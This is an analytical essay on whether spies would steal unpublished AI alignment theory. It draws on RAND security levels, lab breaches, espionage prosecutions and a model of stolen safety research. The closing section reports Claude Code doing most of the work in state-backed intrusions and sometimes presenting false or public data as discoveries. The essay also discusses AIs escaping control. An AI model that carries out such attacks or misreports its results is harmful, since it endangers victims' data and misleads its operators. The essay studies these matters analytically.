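One way to measure those defences is RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop a certain class of attacker. RAND first drew up the scale for model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it to algorithmic insights. The headcounts and budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

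| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
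| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The entry for disloyal employees is a little misleading, because an insider has far less money than a syndicate but already has access. RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority operations.

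RAND assumes that the strongest attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public and access that their governments built up over decades. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how they might use both. While hackers worked on the network, other officers would recruit agents at every rank of the target organisation. A logistics team would try to plant flaws in the hardware before delivery, and specialists would study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. If all this failed, the attackers might break in by force.

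The companies are far from ready for this. In his 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that most of them were between SL2 and SL3. By mid-2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), the leading companies were broadly at SL3, and Anthropic had adopted a few SL4 measures. Even so, in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used access meant for a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

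The most recent assessment is a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding, based on two people familiar with the matter, that both companies were at or just below SL3. They have gained perhaps half a level in almost three years and are still below the level meant to stop a leading state's standard operations. These ratings are for weights. Ideas are harder to guard, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably aim for a lower level of security for its insights than for its weights.

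Reaching SL5 will take years. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security engineers and industry specialists, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues conclude that AI companies face threats from states that no company can counter alone. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority, above any technical defence. Some of the study's writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, but the finding agrees with the other assessments.

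### How much of this applies to a lone theorist

If OpenAI and Anthropic can't reliably keep out a state, a theorist can't either. A large cloud provider may protect its servers well, but the theorist's password, laptop and four friends are easier targets. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit stolen passwords or trick people into revealing them.

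The evidence about motives applies much less to these notes. They have no military use that an official could point to, and nobody has offered to buy them. Of the reasons Ladish and Heim gave, only the strategic importance of AGI remains, and it applies only if somebody in government believes this theory could lead to AGI.

Ladish's talk also gives some support to Wentworth's argument about cost. Ladish thinks the best state hackers can get into almost any target but must choose their targets, because an undiscovered software flaw costs millions of dollars to find and may become useless once a victim notices it. He describes SL4 as possibly good enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list. The theorist is probably not on the list at all. However, this protection may be weakening as AI makes hacking cheaper and agencies can afford to go further down their lists. *Closing the AI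 Security Gap* says that the time between finding a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

A spy might also target a theorist for something other than the theory. Ladish and Heim warned that states could target people who study AI policy if they seemed to know about systems in development. A theorist who exchanges emails with friends at OpenAI could be a target for the same reason, or as a way into the company, since attackers often begin with a less secure partner. The thief would then probably copy the theorist's unpublished notes along with everything else, though someone would still have to recognise their value.

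Yudkowsky's rule about recreating code within a year helps to show when theory deserves the same protection as a company's secrets. The theorist's notes would not meet that standard today, because the theorist could not turn them into a working AGI in a year. They might meet it if someone found the missing insights, or if AI systems learned to do most of the engineering. But the time needed also depends on the thief's ability, and a government with a large AI programme might need far less time than the theorist imagines.

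Aschenbrenner's argument about timing seems to extend to theory. If methods matter years before weights, the ideas behind the methods might matter earlier still. His historical example fits this reading. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret from Nazi Germany, although nobody yet had a reactor or a bomb. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, which gave physicists a material to build one with. The theorist has no comparable result, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks that nearly all important progress in AI now happens inside companies, with academia "surprisingly irrelevant". If he is right, a spy seeking the next breakthrough would have little reason to read a lone theorist's notes.

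A small institute like MIRI is a more likely target. It is a named organization with a staff and a public record of saying that its research matters for AGI, and any interested agency could learn from its 2018 announcement that it had unpublished research. A spy who copied everything MIRI wrote over the next four years would have taken a great deal of research that Soares and Yudkowsky later considered a failure. But they were judging whether it could solve alignment in time, and a government that cared only about capabilities might have found parts of it useful.

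## Why a theft might do little harm or some good

Wentworth and his critics disagree about how likely a harmful theft is, but they agree that it would be bad if a government stole a useful theory and built something with it. A third group doubts that this would be bad. To use a theory of alignment, a government needs chips, engineers and people who can follow the proofs, and a government with all of these is probably already trying to build advanced AI. The theft might then mainly affect how well the government understands what it is building.

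Other countries have a selfish reason to want a state that steals safety research to understand it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a state that loses control of its AI in a rush to get ahead endangers the security of all the others.

Governments have acted on similar reasoning before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, so a Soviet spy who stole the designs would also have served American interests. But the Americans could share them safely because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A theory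 of how minds work may be much harder to share without also helping the recipient build the AI it is meant to make safe.

### Giving alignment methods away

The online essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that states should publish their alignment methods and keep their capabilities research secret. In its example, the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers from an AI system. If the government classifies the method, it gains a temporary lead in safety, but its rivals continue with less safe methods and their systems remain as likely to escape control. If it publishes the method, its rivals' systems become safer and the United States keeps its lead in capabilities. The essay argues that publishing would give up very little lead time for a much larger reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

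Developers would have to publish their training code, their tests and the results of attempts to break their systems, and outsiders would have to reproduce the work before anyone deployed it. An independent authority would decide what counts as an improvement in alignment, and international inspectors would check on governments, as they do for nuclear material. If a method improved both alignment and capabilities, its developers would try to remove the details that matter for capabilities. According to the essay, security agencies would never agree to any of this voluntarily, so democratic institutions would have to force them.

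If the essay is right, a spy who steals an alignment method only takes what its owner should have given away. Theft is a poor way to share it, though, because only one country gets the method and its engineers can't ask the inventors about unclear steps. They may also suspect that the victim planted a flawed version.

The essay understates the strategic downside of publishing alignment methods. It says there is none, yet it accepts "a small capability cost" for mixed methods such as RLHF when nobody can remove the sensitive details. Sensitive details might make up most of a general theory of agents.

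### What rival states could share

Bucknall and colleagues are more selective. They assess four possible areas of cooperation on technical safety by whether working together might advance the world's most capable AI, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give somebody a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | What it includes | Main risks | Verdict |
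|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a backdoor could let a rival fake compliance | Well suited |
| Protocols | Shared safety standards and definitions of an AI incident | States could bend the standards to suit themselves | Well suited |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | A partner could use them for capabilities research or tamper with them | More difficult |
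| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | Techniques for getting the best out of a model could improve a rival's systems; some tests involve national secrets | More difficult |

Bucknall and colleagues add that governments should not avoid the two harder areas altogether. They think rivals could even develop common standards for protecting model weights, as long as each kept its own defences secret.

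Bucknall and colleagues' view of evaluations conflicts with that of *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, which counts tests among the safest things to publish. They give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Evaluators use this instruction to find out how much a model can do, but it also makes the model better at many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability can also show a government whether it is getting closer to building a system with that ability. So even work that only measures AI can help a thief, although a test for biased answers would help much less than a test for hacking skill.

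They did not assess alignment theory, but their criteria show where the risk from stealing it would lie. The theorist's notes contain nothing about data centres or military networks, and copying them would not give a thief access to anyone's systems. The notes could still help one government more than its rivals.

A thief also gains less if it can read most of the field's work for free. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers have been Chinese. Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors, but anyone can read the published ones, so the Chinese government would need to steal only what researchers haven't published.

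### Research that nobody notices

Vanessa Kosoy, research lead at the alignment group CORAL, works on the kind of theory that Bucknall and colleagues left out. Kosoy was the reader who objected, in a comment on Wentworth's essay, that the Nobody Cares model is self-defeating. Kosoy did not expect to build an aligned AGI alone, so the work could do good only if it was well enough known that whoever built AGI used it. Even a theorist who joined the AGI project would need a reputation to attract money and talented people to it.

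Kosoy also thought that alignment needed more people, many of whom would have to come from the rest of computer science. Some of them would want recognition, as Kosoy did, and a field whose researchers try to keep it obscure can't offer much of it.

The objection counts against secrecy because a government can't use research it has never seen to make its AGI safer. It also gives theorists less reason to take comfort in being ignored, since they can't reach the people who build AGI without becoming visible to spies too.

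Wentworth replied that the right readers could find a theory even if it never became famous. People who think hard about alignment will run into questions such as how to find human concepts inside a machine, and will look for answers. Engineers who are only trying to build AGI are much less likely to ask those questions. He thought tools for inspecting models would need a wide audience, but much of the theory behind them would not.

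Kosoy could imagine a group that would build an unaligned AGI if alignment research were obscure but would use the research if it were famous. Kosoy admitted that such a group might be too badly run to succeed anyway. A government programme could be such a group, and if its spies brought it the research, the research would not need to be famous for the programme to use it.

Secrecy can also make a theory worse. In the 2021 discussion of MIRI, Kosoy, who received funding from the institute, thought its lack of openness showed too much confidence that it could find the right approach without outside criticism. Kosoy was worried mainly about MIRI's management and broad plans, but secrecy also leaves fewer people to find mistakes in a proof. A government that stole a flawed safety theory might trust its system more than it should.

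### When stolen theory makes AGI safer

Kosoy accepted some risk that theoretical work would speed up AGI. Kosoy thought AGI built on theoretical insight, even if it came sooner, was more likely to turn out well than AGI built by trial and error, especially if the same insights helped with alignment.

Another commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested a simple model for deciding when a new paper does more good than harm, and it works for stolen notes too. Suppose a government needs C units of capabilities research to build AGI, and can control the AGI only if it has at least A units of alignment research by then. Its own scientists produce r units of alignment research for every unit of capabilities research. The stolen notes contain c units of capabilities research and a units of alignment research, so the scientists have only C − c units of capabilities research left to do. When they finish,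 the government's total alignment research is

r(C − c) + a

Without the theft it would have been rC. The theft changes the total by a − rc, which is positive if a/c is greater than r, so the notes make the government safer if they contain more alignment research per unit of capabilities research than its own scientists produce.

Suppose C is 100, A is 50 and r is 0.4. Without a theft, the government reaches AGI with 40 units of alignment research and loses control. If it steals notes with 10 units of capabilities research and 20 of alignment research, it has 0.4 × 90 + 20 = 56 units and keeps control. If the notes contain only 2 units of alignment research, it has 38 and still loses control, after doing a tenth less work.

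A more careful government, with an r of 0.52, would have reached 52 units by itself. If it steals the second set of notes, it ends up with 48.8, so the theft causes a disaster. For a government far above or far below 50, neither set of notes changes whether it keeps control.

The commenter doubted the assumption that research accumulates smoothly in interchangeable units. Half of a safety proof may be worth nothing. Wentworth also rejected a better ratio as a sufficient goal, because the world could achieve one and still not do enough to survive. But the model shows that the same notes can help one thief and harm another. It also implies that almost any alignment research would improve a very careless government's prospects if that government used it.

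### Thieves who ignore the warnings

A careless government might well not use the stolen alignment research. In the first example, the government has to use at least 14 of the 20 stolen units to keep control. If it uses 10, it fails to keep control and reaches AGI sooner than it would have without the theft.

Safety work takes time, and officials who think they are in a race will be tempted to skip it. A participant in a separate online debate about publishing expected many developers to go as fast as they could regardless, and thought the world would be lucky if they took serious precautions, even widely known ones. An intelligence service might make this worse by passing on only the pages its engineers had asked for.

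However, no government wants an AGI that ignores its orders, so governments have a strong motive to use whatever helps them control one. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* describes three limits on dictators: they need workers, their enforcers have families and consciences, and watching everybody takes more people than a regime can trust. The essay argues that AI could remove all three, and gives this as a reason for openness about alignment. But a machine that replaces a reluctant soldier has to be obedient, and many alignment methods are ways of making machines do what their owners want, so alignment research could also help a dictator.

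Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. They also argue that a state that builds a highly capable AI and keeps control of it would directly threaten its rivals' survival. Stolen safety research that helped a state control its AI could therefore give that state power over everyone else.

People who expect an uncontrolled AGI to kill everyone will probably prefer that even a dictator's AGI be under control, while those who think control is fairly easy and permanent tyranny is the more likely disaster will not want the dictator to get any help. For now, stolen theory would add little to repression, because governments can already watch and punish people without a theory of agents.

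### The leader's margin and the incentive to race

A theft could also make another country's AGI less safe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith lists three factors in building advanced AI safely, which are progress on safety, evaluation of risk, and restraint in developing capabilities. A project can hold back without being overtaken only if it is far enough ahead.

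Yudkowsky thought a careful project would need a lead of at least a year. Suppose a project is 15 months ahead of its closest rival and needs 12 for safety work. If a theft saves the rival six months, the project has nine months left and must either cut its safety work by three months or risk coming second. The same theft by a government five years behind would hardly matter. The rival's theft would also matter less if the project had never intended to spend its lead on safety.

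*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who thinks that even a small lead in AI may begin to grow. The essay quotes him to show why competition is dangerous, but his view also weakens its case for publishing. If small leads grow, a country that gives away a second of lead time today might be giving up a much longer lead later.

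The opposite argument is that theft discourages countries and companies from racing. One online post compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any trained model, nobody could profit or gain a military advantage by training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge incentive to get there first. The post concludes that each improvement in security may make racing more attractive.

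The post's writer noticed that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though states can probably already steal from the leading AI companies, which by this argument should scare investors away. *Harrison D's Shortform* offers a possible explanation. Thieves may use stolen models mostly in countries such as China, where the American companies did not expect to sell much anyway, so the thefts cost them little. If so, weak security discourages racing less than the original post assumes. That post also leaves out the danger that thieves will misuse what they take, and its writer concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

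The argument applies even less to the theorist's notes, since no company will cancel a data centre because someone might steal them.

### Which thefts would matter

Stealing safety research changes nothing if the thief already has the same ideas from open papers, can't tell whether the theory is right, or is too far from AGI to use it. Stealing the theorist's half-finished proofs would most likely change nothing, because nobody has yet shown that they work.

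A theft would help if a government was about to build AGI anyway, was close to being able to control it, and wanted to be careful. Its engineers might use a stolen, tested method for detecting deception to find a fault they would otherwise have missed. People in other countries would benefit too, as long as they had less to fear from that government than from its AGI escaping control.

A theft would do the most harm if spies took a nearly complete theory of agents from a careful project that was little more than a year ahead. A reckless rival could use the theory to catch up and skip the safety work, and the careful project would then have to choose between rushing its own safety work and letting the rival finish first. A dictatorship could do great harm even if it studied the safety chapters, because it might learn from them how to build an AGI that never refuses an order.

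## Whether spies notice and obtain AI research

Spies have clearly noticed AI companies. There has been one conviction, one ongoing prosecution, and several reported intrusions and approaches to staff. Much less is known about people like the theorist, who have no company and nothing to sell.

| Target | What the thief sought or took | State | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | More than 2,000 pages on AI infrastructure | China, as the beneficiary | A jury convicted a former engineer in January 2026 |
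| OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | Conversations about new technology | None known | Insiders described the breach to a newspaper |
| Fewer than ten people linked to one American AI organisation, May 2024 | Probably unpublished information about generative AI | China suspected | Security researchers found the emails; no known charges |
| An OpenAI executive conference room, September 2026 | Conversations | Saudi Arabia suspected | A former engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of interception |
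| A Google AI engineer, 2026 | Unknown | Not named | Google's security team thought the person who approached him was most likely a spy |

### Inside Google and OpenAI

On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets from Google. He had been an engineer there, so he did not need to break in. According to Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, the Justice Department said he stole more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure for the benefit of China. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

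When the US Department of Justice first charged Ding in 2024, it alleged in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that he was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers.

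The conviction shows less about Chinese intelligence than the word "espionage" suggests. Under American law, prosecutors in such a case must show that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would, but not that the government asked for it. Ding had started his own company in China and applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help the country match the best computing infrastructure abroad. If he chose the documents himself, he recognised their value as an insider, and no spy agency had to notice them. One of the theorist's four friends could do the same, but would have far more trouble finding a buyer for half-finished proofs than for Google's chip designs.

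A breach at OpenAI comes closer to a theft of unpublished ideas. Early in 2023, a hacker stole details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The *New York Times* reported this in July 2024, citing two people who knew about the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Unpublished theory is also often found in messages between colleagues.

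OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. No public evidence contradicts that belief. Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, warned the board in a memo after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, which learned of it from insiders some fifteen months later.

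### The recorder behind the television

In September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room that its executives used. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had joined the company as an engineer in July 2025, put it there. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not gone to trial.

The FBI alleges that on 24 September Alfozan began using his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build, install and encrypt a recorder. Forlini reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) that Alfozan also allegedly used an office tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the company's leaders met. OpenAI determined that the recorder was installed around 28 September. Two days later, a specialist team searching the room for listening devices found it in a USB port on the back of a television, under a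 piece of toilet paper.

OpenAI called the FBI and restricted Alfozan's access to its network and parts of its offices. He still entered the room on 5 October, according to the FBI, and a security camera filmed him checking behind the television for a recorder that was no longer there. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

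Executives used the room to discuss proprietary research, technical progress, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan was not authorized to attend those meetings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but a recorder could still have captured valuable algorithmic secrets.

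The alleged Saudi contacts emerged in a court filing on 18 October. The next day, CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* that prosecutors said the engineer had been in touch with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the United States. They also said that after his arrest, his wife and infant son flew out on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official.

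Prosecutors alleged that an unnamed member of the royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a summary of reporting by *WIRED*, includes a WhatsApp message that this person allegedly sent in May: "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors took to mean he agreed.

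Alfozan's lawyers said he had bought one-way tickets for his family more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, because he and his wife planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and was due to have a citizenship interview in November. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports the prosecutors' reply that Saudi officials bought new tickets after the arrest so that his wife and son could leave sooner. According to prosecutors, Alfozan had told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

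The only charge is one count of intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not settled on a motive. They wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover Alfozan's entire bail, which Tse said seemed like a blank cheque. On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

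Alfozan's lawyer told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors say they are still investigating, and they want to know what he intended to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer. They allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). On 25 November they asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date.

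The contacts with Saudi officials are consistent with Alfozan being a spy, but they are also roughly what one would expect if a rich country was trying to hire a successful engineer back from California and helped his family when he got into trouble. No public evidence shows that a Saudi official asked for the recordings or received one. If Saudi Arabia had hired him, it would have gained much of what he knew without stealing anything.

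### What officials and companies said in 2026

In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In September, the US government issued an advisory about "malicious distillation" by AI companies based in China. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic had complained of this in February, saying three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

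Distillation can copy much of what a model does without a break-in, which gives Chinese companies a cheap alternative to stealing research. But it works only on a model that answers questions, so it can't be used to obtain a theorist's notes.

In a securities filing before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic wrote that it had been and would continue to be the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Companies must disclose risks to investors, so such a filing is likely to list anything that might go wrong, but Anthropic said the false applications had already happened. It did not say who sent them. North Korea has placed many remote workers in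 Western technology companies under false names, mostly to collect their salaries, so a fake applicant may have no interest in research.

On 8 December the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Of the official warnings, this one is closest to the theorist's fear, because it lists research separately from models. But the NSA named no country and described no case. It was also responding to reports that it was slowing down AI development, so it had a reason to stress the threat it was helping the labs counter.

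In the *Times* investigation, which drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, an engineer in Google's AI division said that a woman approached him at a gym in New York, claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected attempts at seduction had nearly doubled in a year. Prokerala also reports that three House committee chairmen described Alice Huang, an executive at the company Megaspeed, as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had a relationship with her and said he did not believe she was a spy. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated.

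Together, the statements are good evidence that foreign intelligence services want what the leading companies have. But an intelligence officer can find the important people at Google or OpenAI on LinkedIn without understanding any research, so spies' interest in those people is little evidence about whether they would pick out an obscure theorist.

### Targets without a laboratory

In May 2024 Proofpoint, an email-security company, described a phishing campaign against American AI experts in universities, private companies and government. The sender claimed to be having problems with an AI tool and asked the recipient to look at an attached file or pass it to a technical colleague. Opening the file installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

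Proofpoint knew of fewer than ten recipients, and all seemed to be connected to a single leading American AI organisation. It thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It did not firmly attribute the campaign to any state, though other researchers had linked SugarGh0st to Chinese-speaking operators. In October 2024 OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group, which it identified as the one behind this campaign, had sent similar emails to its employees and that its defences had stopped them.

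So the attackers chose individuals, including some who worked outside companies, apparently because of the organisation these people were connected to. If the theorist has a friend at OpenAI, this campaign is a reason for both of them to be careful with attachments, but it is not evidence that anyone wanted the theorist's ideas.

North Korea has targeted individuals for their own unpublished work. In January 2021, Google reported that a group backed by the North Korean government had set up a research blog and fake online identities, befriended security researchers, and invited them to collaborate. Those who accepted received a project file containing malware. These researchers were often little known outside their field, and the only secrets many of them had were their own discoveries.

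An undisclosed software flaw, however, is very different from alignment theory, because a government hacker can recognise it at once and use it the same week. The campaign confirms Wentworth's view that a state will pay attention when research offers an immediate gain, and shows that obscurity does little to protect researchers who do such work.

Hackers have also targeted academics in larger numbers. In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with hacking universities for Iran's Revolutionary Guards and other customers. They allegedly targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts, broke into about 8,000, and stole 31.5 terabytes of data from 320 universities in 22 countries. In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported that Iranian hackers were posing as assistants to technology executives to steal the passwords of Israeli computer scientists and security experts.

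Both operations show that states find professors worth targeting, and the first shows how a thief can obtain research without deciding in advance which pieces matter. But no public report describes a state breaking into MIRI or any other AI safety organisation to take its research.

### What agencies pick up without choosing a target

Agencies can also copy communications first and decide later whose to examine. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, Britain's GCHQ copied traffic from undersea cables, keeping the content for about three days and the records of who had contacted whom for about thirty. The documents also describe how the NSA and GCHQ tapped the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, where much of the traffic was then unencrypted. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA processed more than 181 million new records from those links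 in one month.

Before Google encrypted the links between its data centres, a theorist's notes could have passed through a spy agency's computers when Google copied them from one centre to another. Analysts would then have searched the material using selectors, such as an email address or a phrase. If nothing in the notes matched, the system would have deleted them within days to make room. An agency tapping those links now would get encrypted data. It could store the data in the hope of decrypting it one day, but it would need a reason to keep the theorist's traffic rather than somebody else's.

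Spies who break into an email provider can avoid the encryption. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that let people into their email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the hackers read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. It also found that the key, combined with another flaw in Microsoft's systems, could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account.

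The hackers used this access mainly on officials who dealt with China. They could have read a theorist's mail with almost no extra effort, but they seem to have preferred the State Department's mail. This supports Wentworth's view, because the hackers could open nearly every account and still chose only a few hundred. Each extra victim made discovery more likely, and at the time somebody would have had to go through whatever they took.

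A spy agency can also obtain a theorist's work while targeting someone else. If it takes the whole mailbox of a government adviser, a foreign collaborator or an employee of an AI company, it gets all the emails and attachments the theorist sent that person. Copies of the notes might also be in the mailboxes or on the laptops of the theorist's four friends. The closer those friends' ties to AI companies, the more likely a state already has a copy.

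### Whether a machine would read the notes

Wentworth's argument about cost assumed that a person would have to do the reading. In November 2025, Anthropic published strong evidence against that assumption. In September it had discovered that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. A few of the attacks succeeded.

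Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. During one of the successful break-ins, the operators had Claude search the victim's databases, extract the contents, identify proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. A person then approved what to take.

Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details needed to confirm its account. But they mostly disputed how independently Claude had hacked, and summarising and sorting documents is much easier for a language model than hacking.

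Other reports from 2025 also describe people using or developing AI to analyse stolen or intercepted data. In August Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to analyse their financial records to decide how much ransom to demand. In March the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Israel's military intelligence was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages, so that officers could ask it questions about the people they were watching. It isn't clear whether the model had gone into use.

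Ukraine's cyber-response agency found a more primitive example that July, in malware it linked to Russian military intelligence. The malware used a language model to write commands for copying documents from a victim's computer. The commands selected files by type rather than content, so a thief would still have needed another way to sort them.

Forty pages of notes contain about 20,000 words, or some 27,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read them for less than three cents, and could read that many pages from each of a million people for about $27,000. Paying people $50 an hour to do the same job would cost $50 million if each set of notes took an hour.

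But an agency would still have to find the useful notes among those the model picked out. Suppose ten of the million sets of notes contain something valuable, and the model flags nine of them along with 1% of the rest. About 10,000 sets would be flagged, and only one in 1,100 of those would be valuable. A specialist who took a day to review each set would need forty years. Forty specialists could finish in one year, which is within what RAND thinks a leading state devotes to a standard operation. But the state would have to want AI theory enough to assign them to it. A better model would shorten the list, especially if it could check the proofs.

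Automated reading therefore removes one of Wentworth's reasons not to worry but leaves another, because a model will rank the notes highly only if somebody has told it to look for them. If an agency asks for passwords, weapons and diplomatic plans, the model will rank forty pages on self-referential reasoning near the bottom. If the agency later adds new ideas for building AI to the request, the model can search everything the agency has kept, and the theorist's years of obscurity will have protected the notes very little.

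### A theft nobody has reported

No public case shows a state stealing alignment theory. Ding took infrastructure plans, and prosecutors have not said that Alfozan recorded any safety research. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's forum might have seen some safety research, since the company had safety researchers in 2023, but the published accounts do not mention any, and the company did not think a state was involved.

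This silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A careful spy copies the notes and leaves the originals in place, and the theorist has nobody checking for intruders. OpenAI found the recorder because it employs people to look for such things. The State Department detected the 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service because it paid for detailed logs that many other customers did not have. Even a victim who discovers a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for over a year.

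Suppose the public would learn of only 5% of state thefts of alignment theory. Someone who put the chance that a state had stolen one particular theorist's notes at 10% should lower it to about 9.5% after hearing of no theft. Hearing of no thefts is much stronger evidence against a large campaign. If states had carried out a hundred thefts, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them would have stayed secret is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

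The 5% is a guess, and a single break-in at a cloud provider could expose a hundred theorists but give the public only one chance to learn of it. Still, intelligence services have been caught going after chip designs, software flaws, diplomats' email and professors' passwords. If they had also been widely seeking alignment theory, a researcher would probably have noticed a suspicious email attachment by now and told the others.

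## How much safety research helps someone build AGI

The theorist's stolen notes would help a spy agency build AGI only if they were useful for that and someone recognized how. Safety researchers have published enough since 2017 for outsiders to check what AI developers have taken from their work. Developers have taken a great deal from one training method and something from research on how models work inside. No one has documented them taking anything from the theory of agents.

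### From backflips to chatbots

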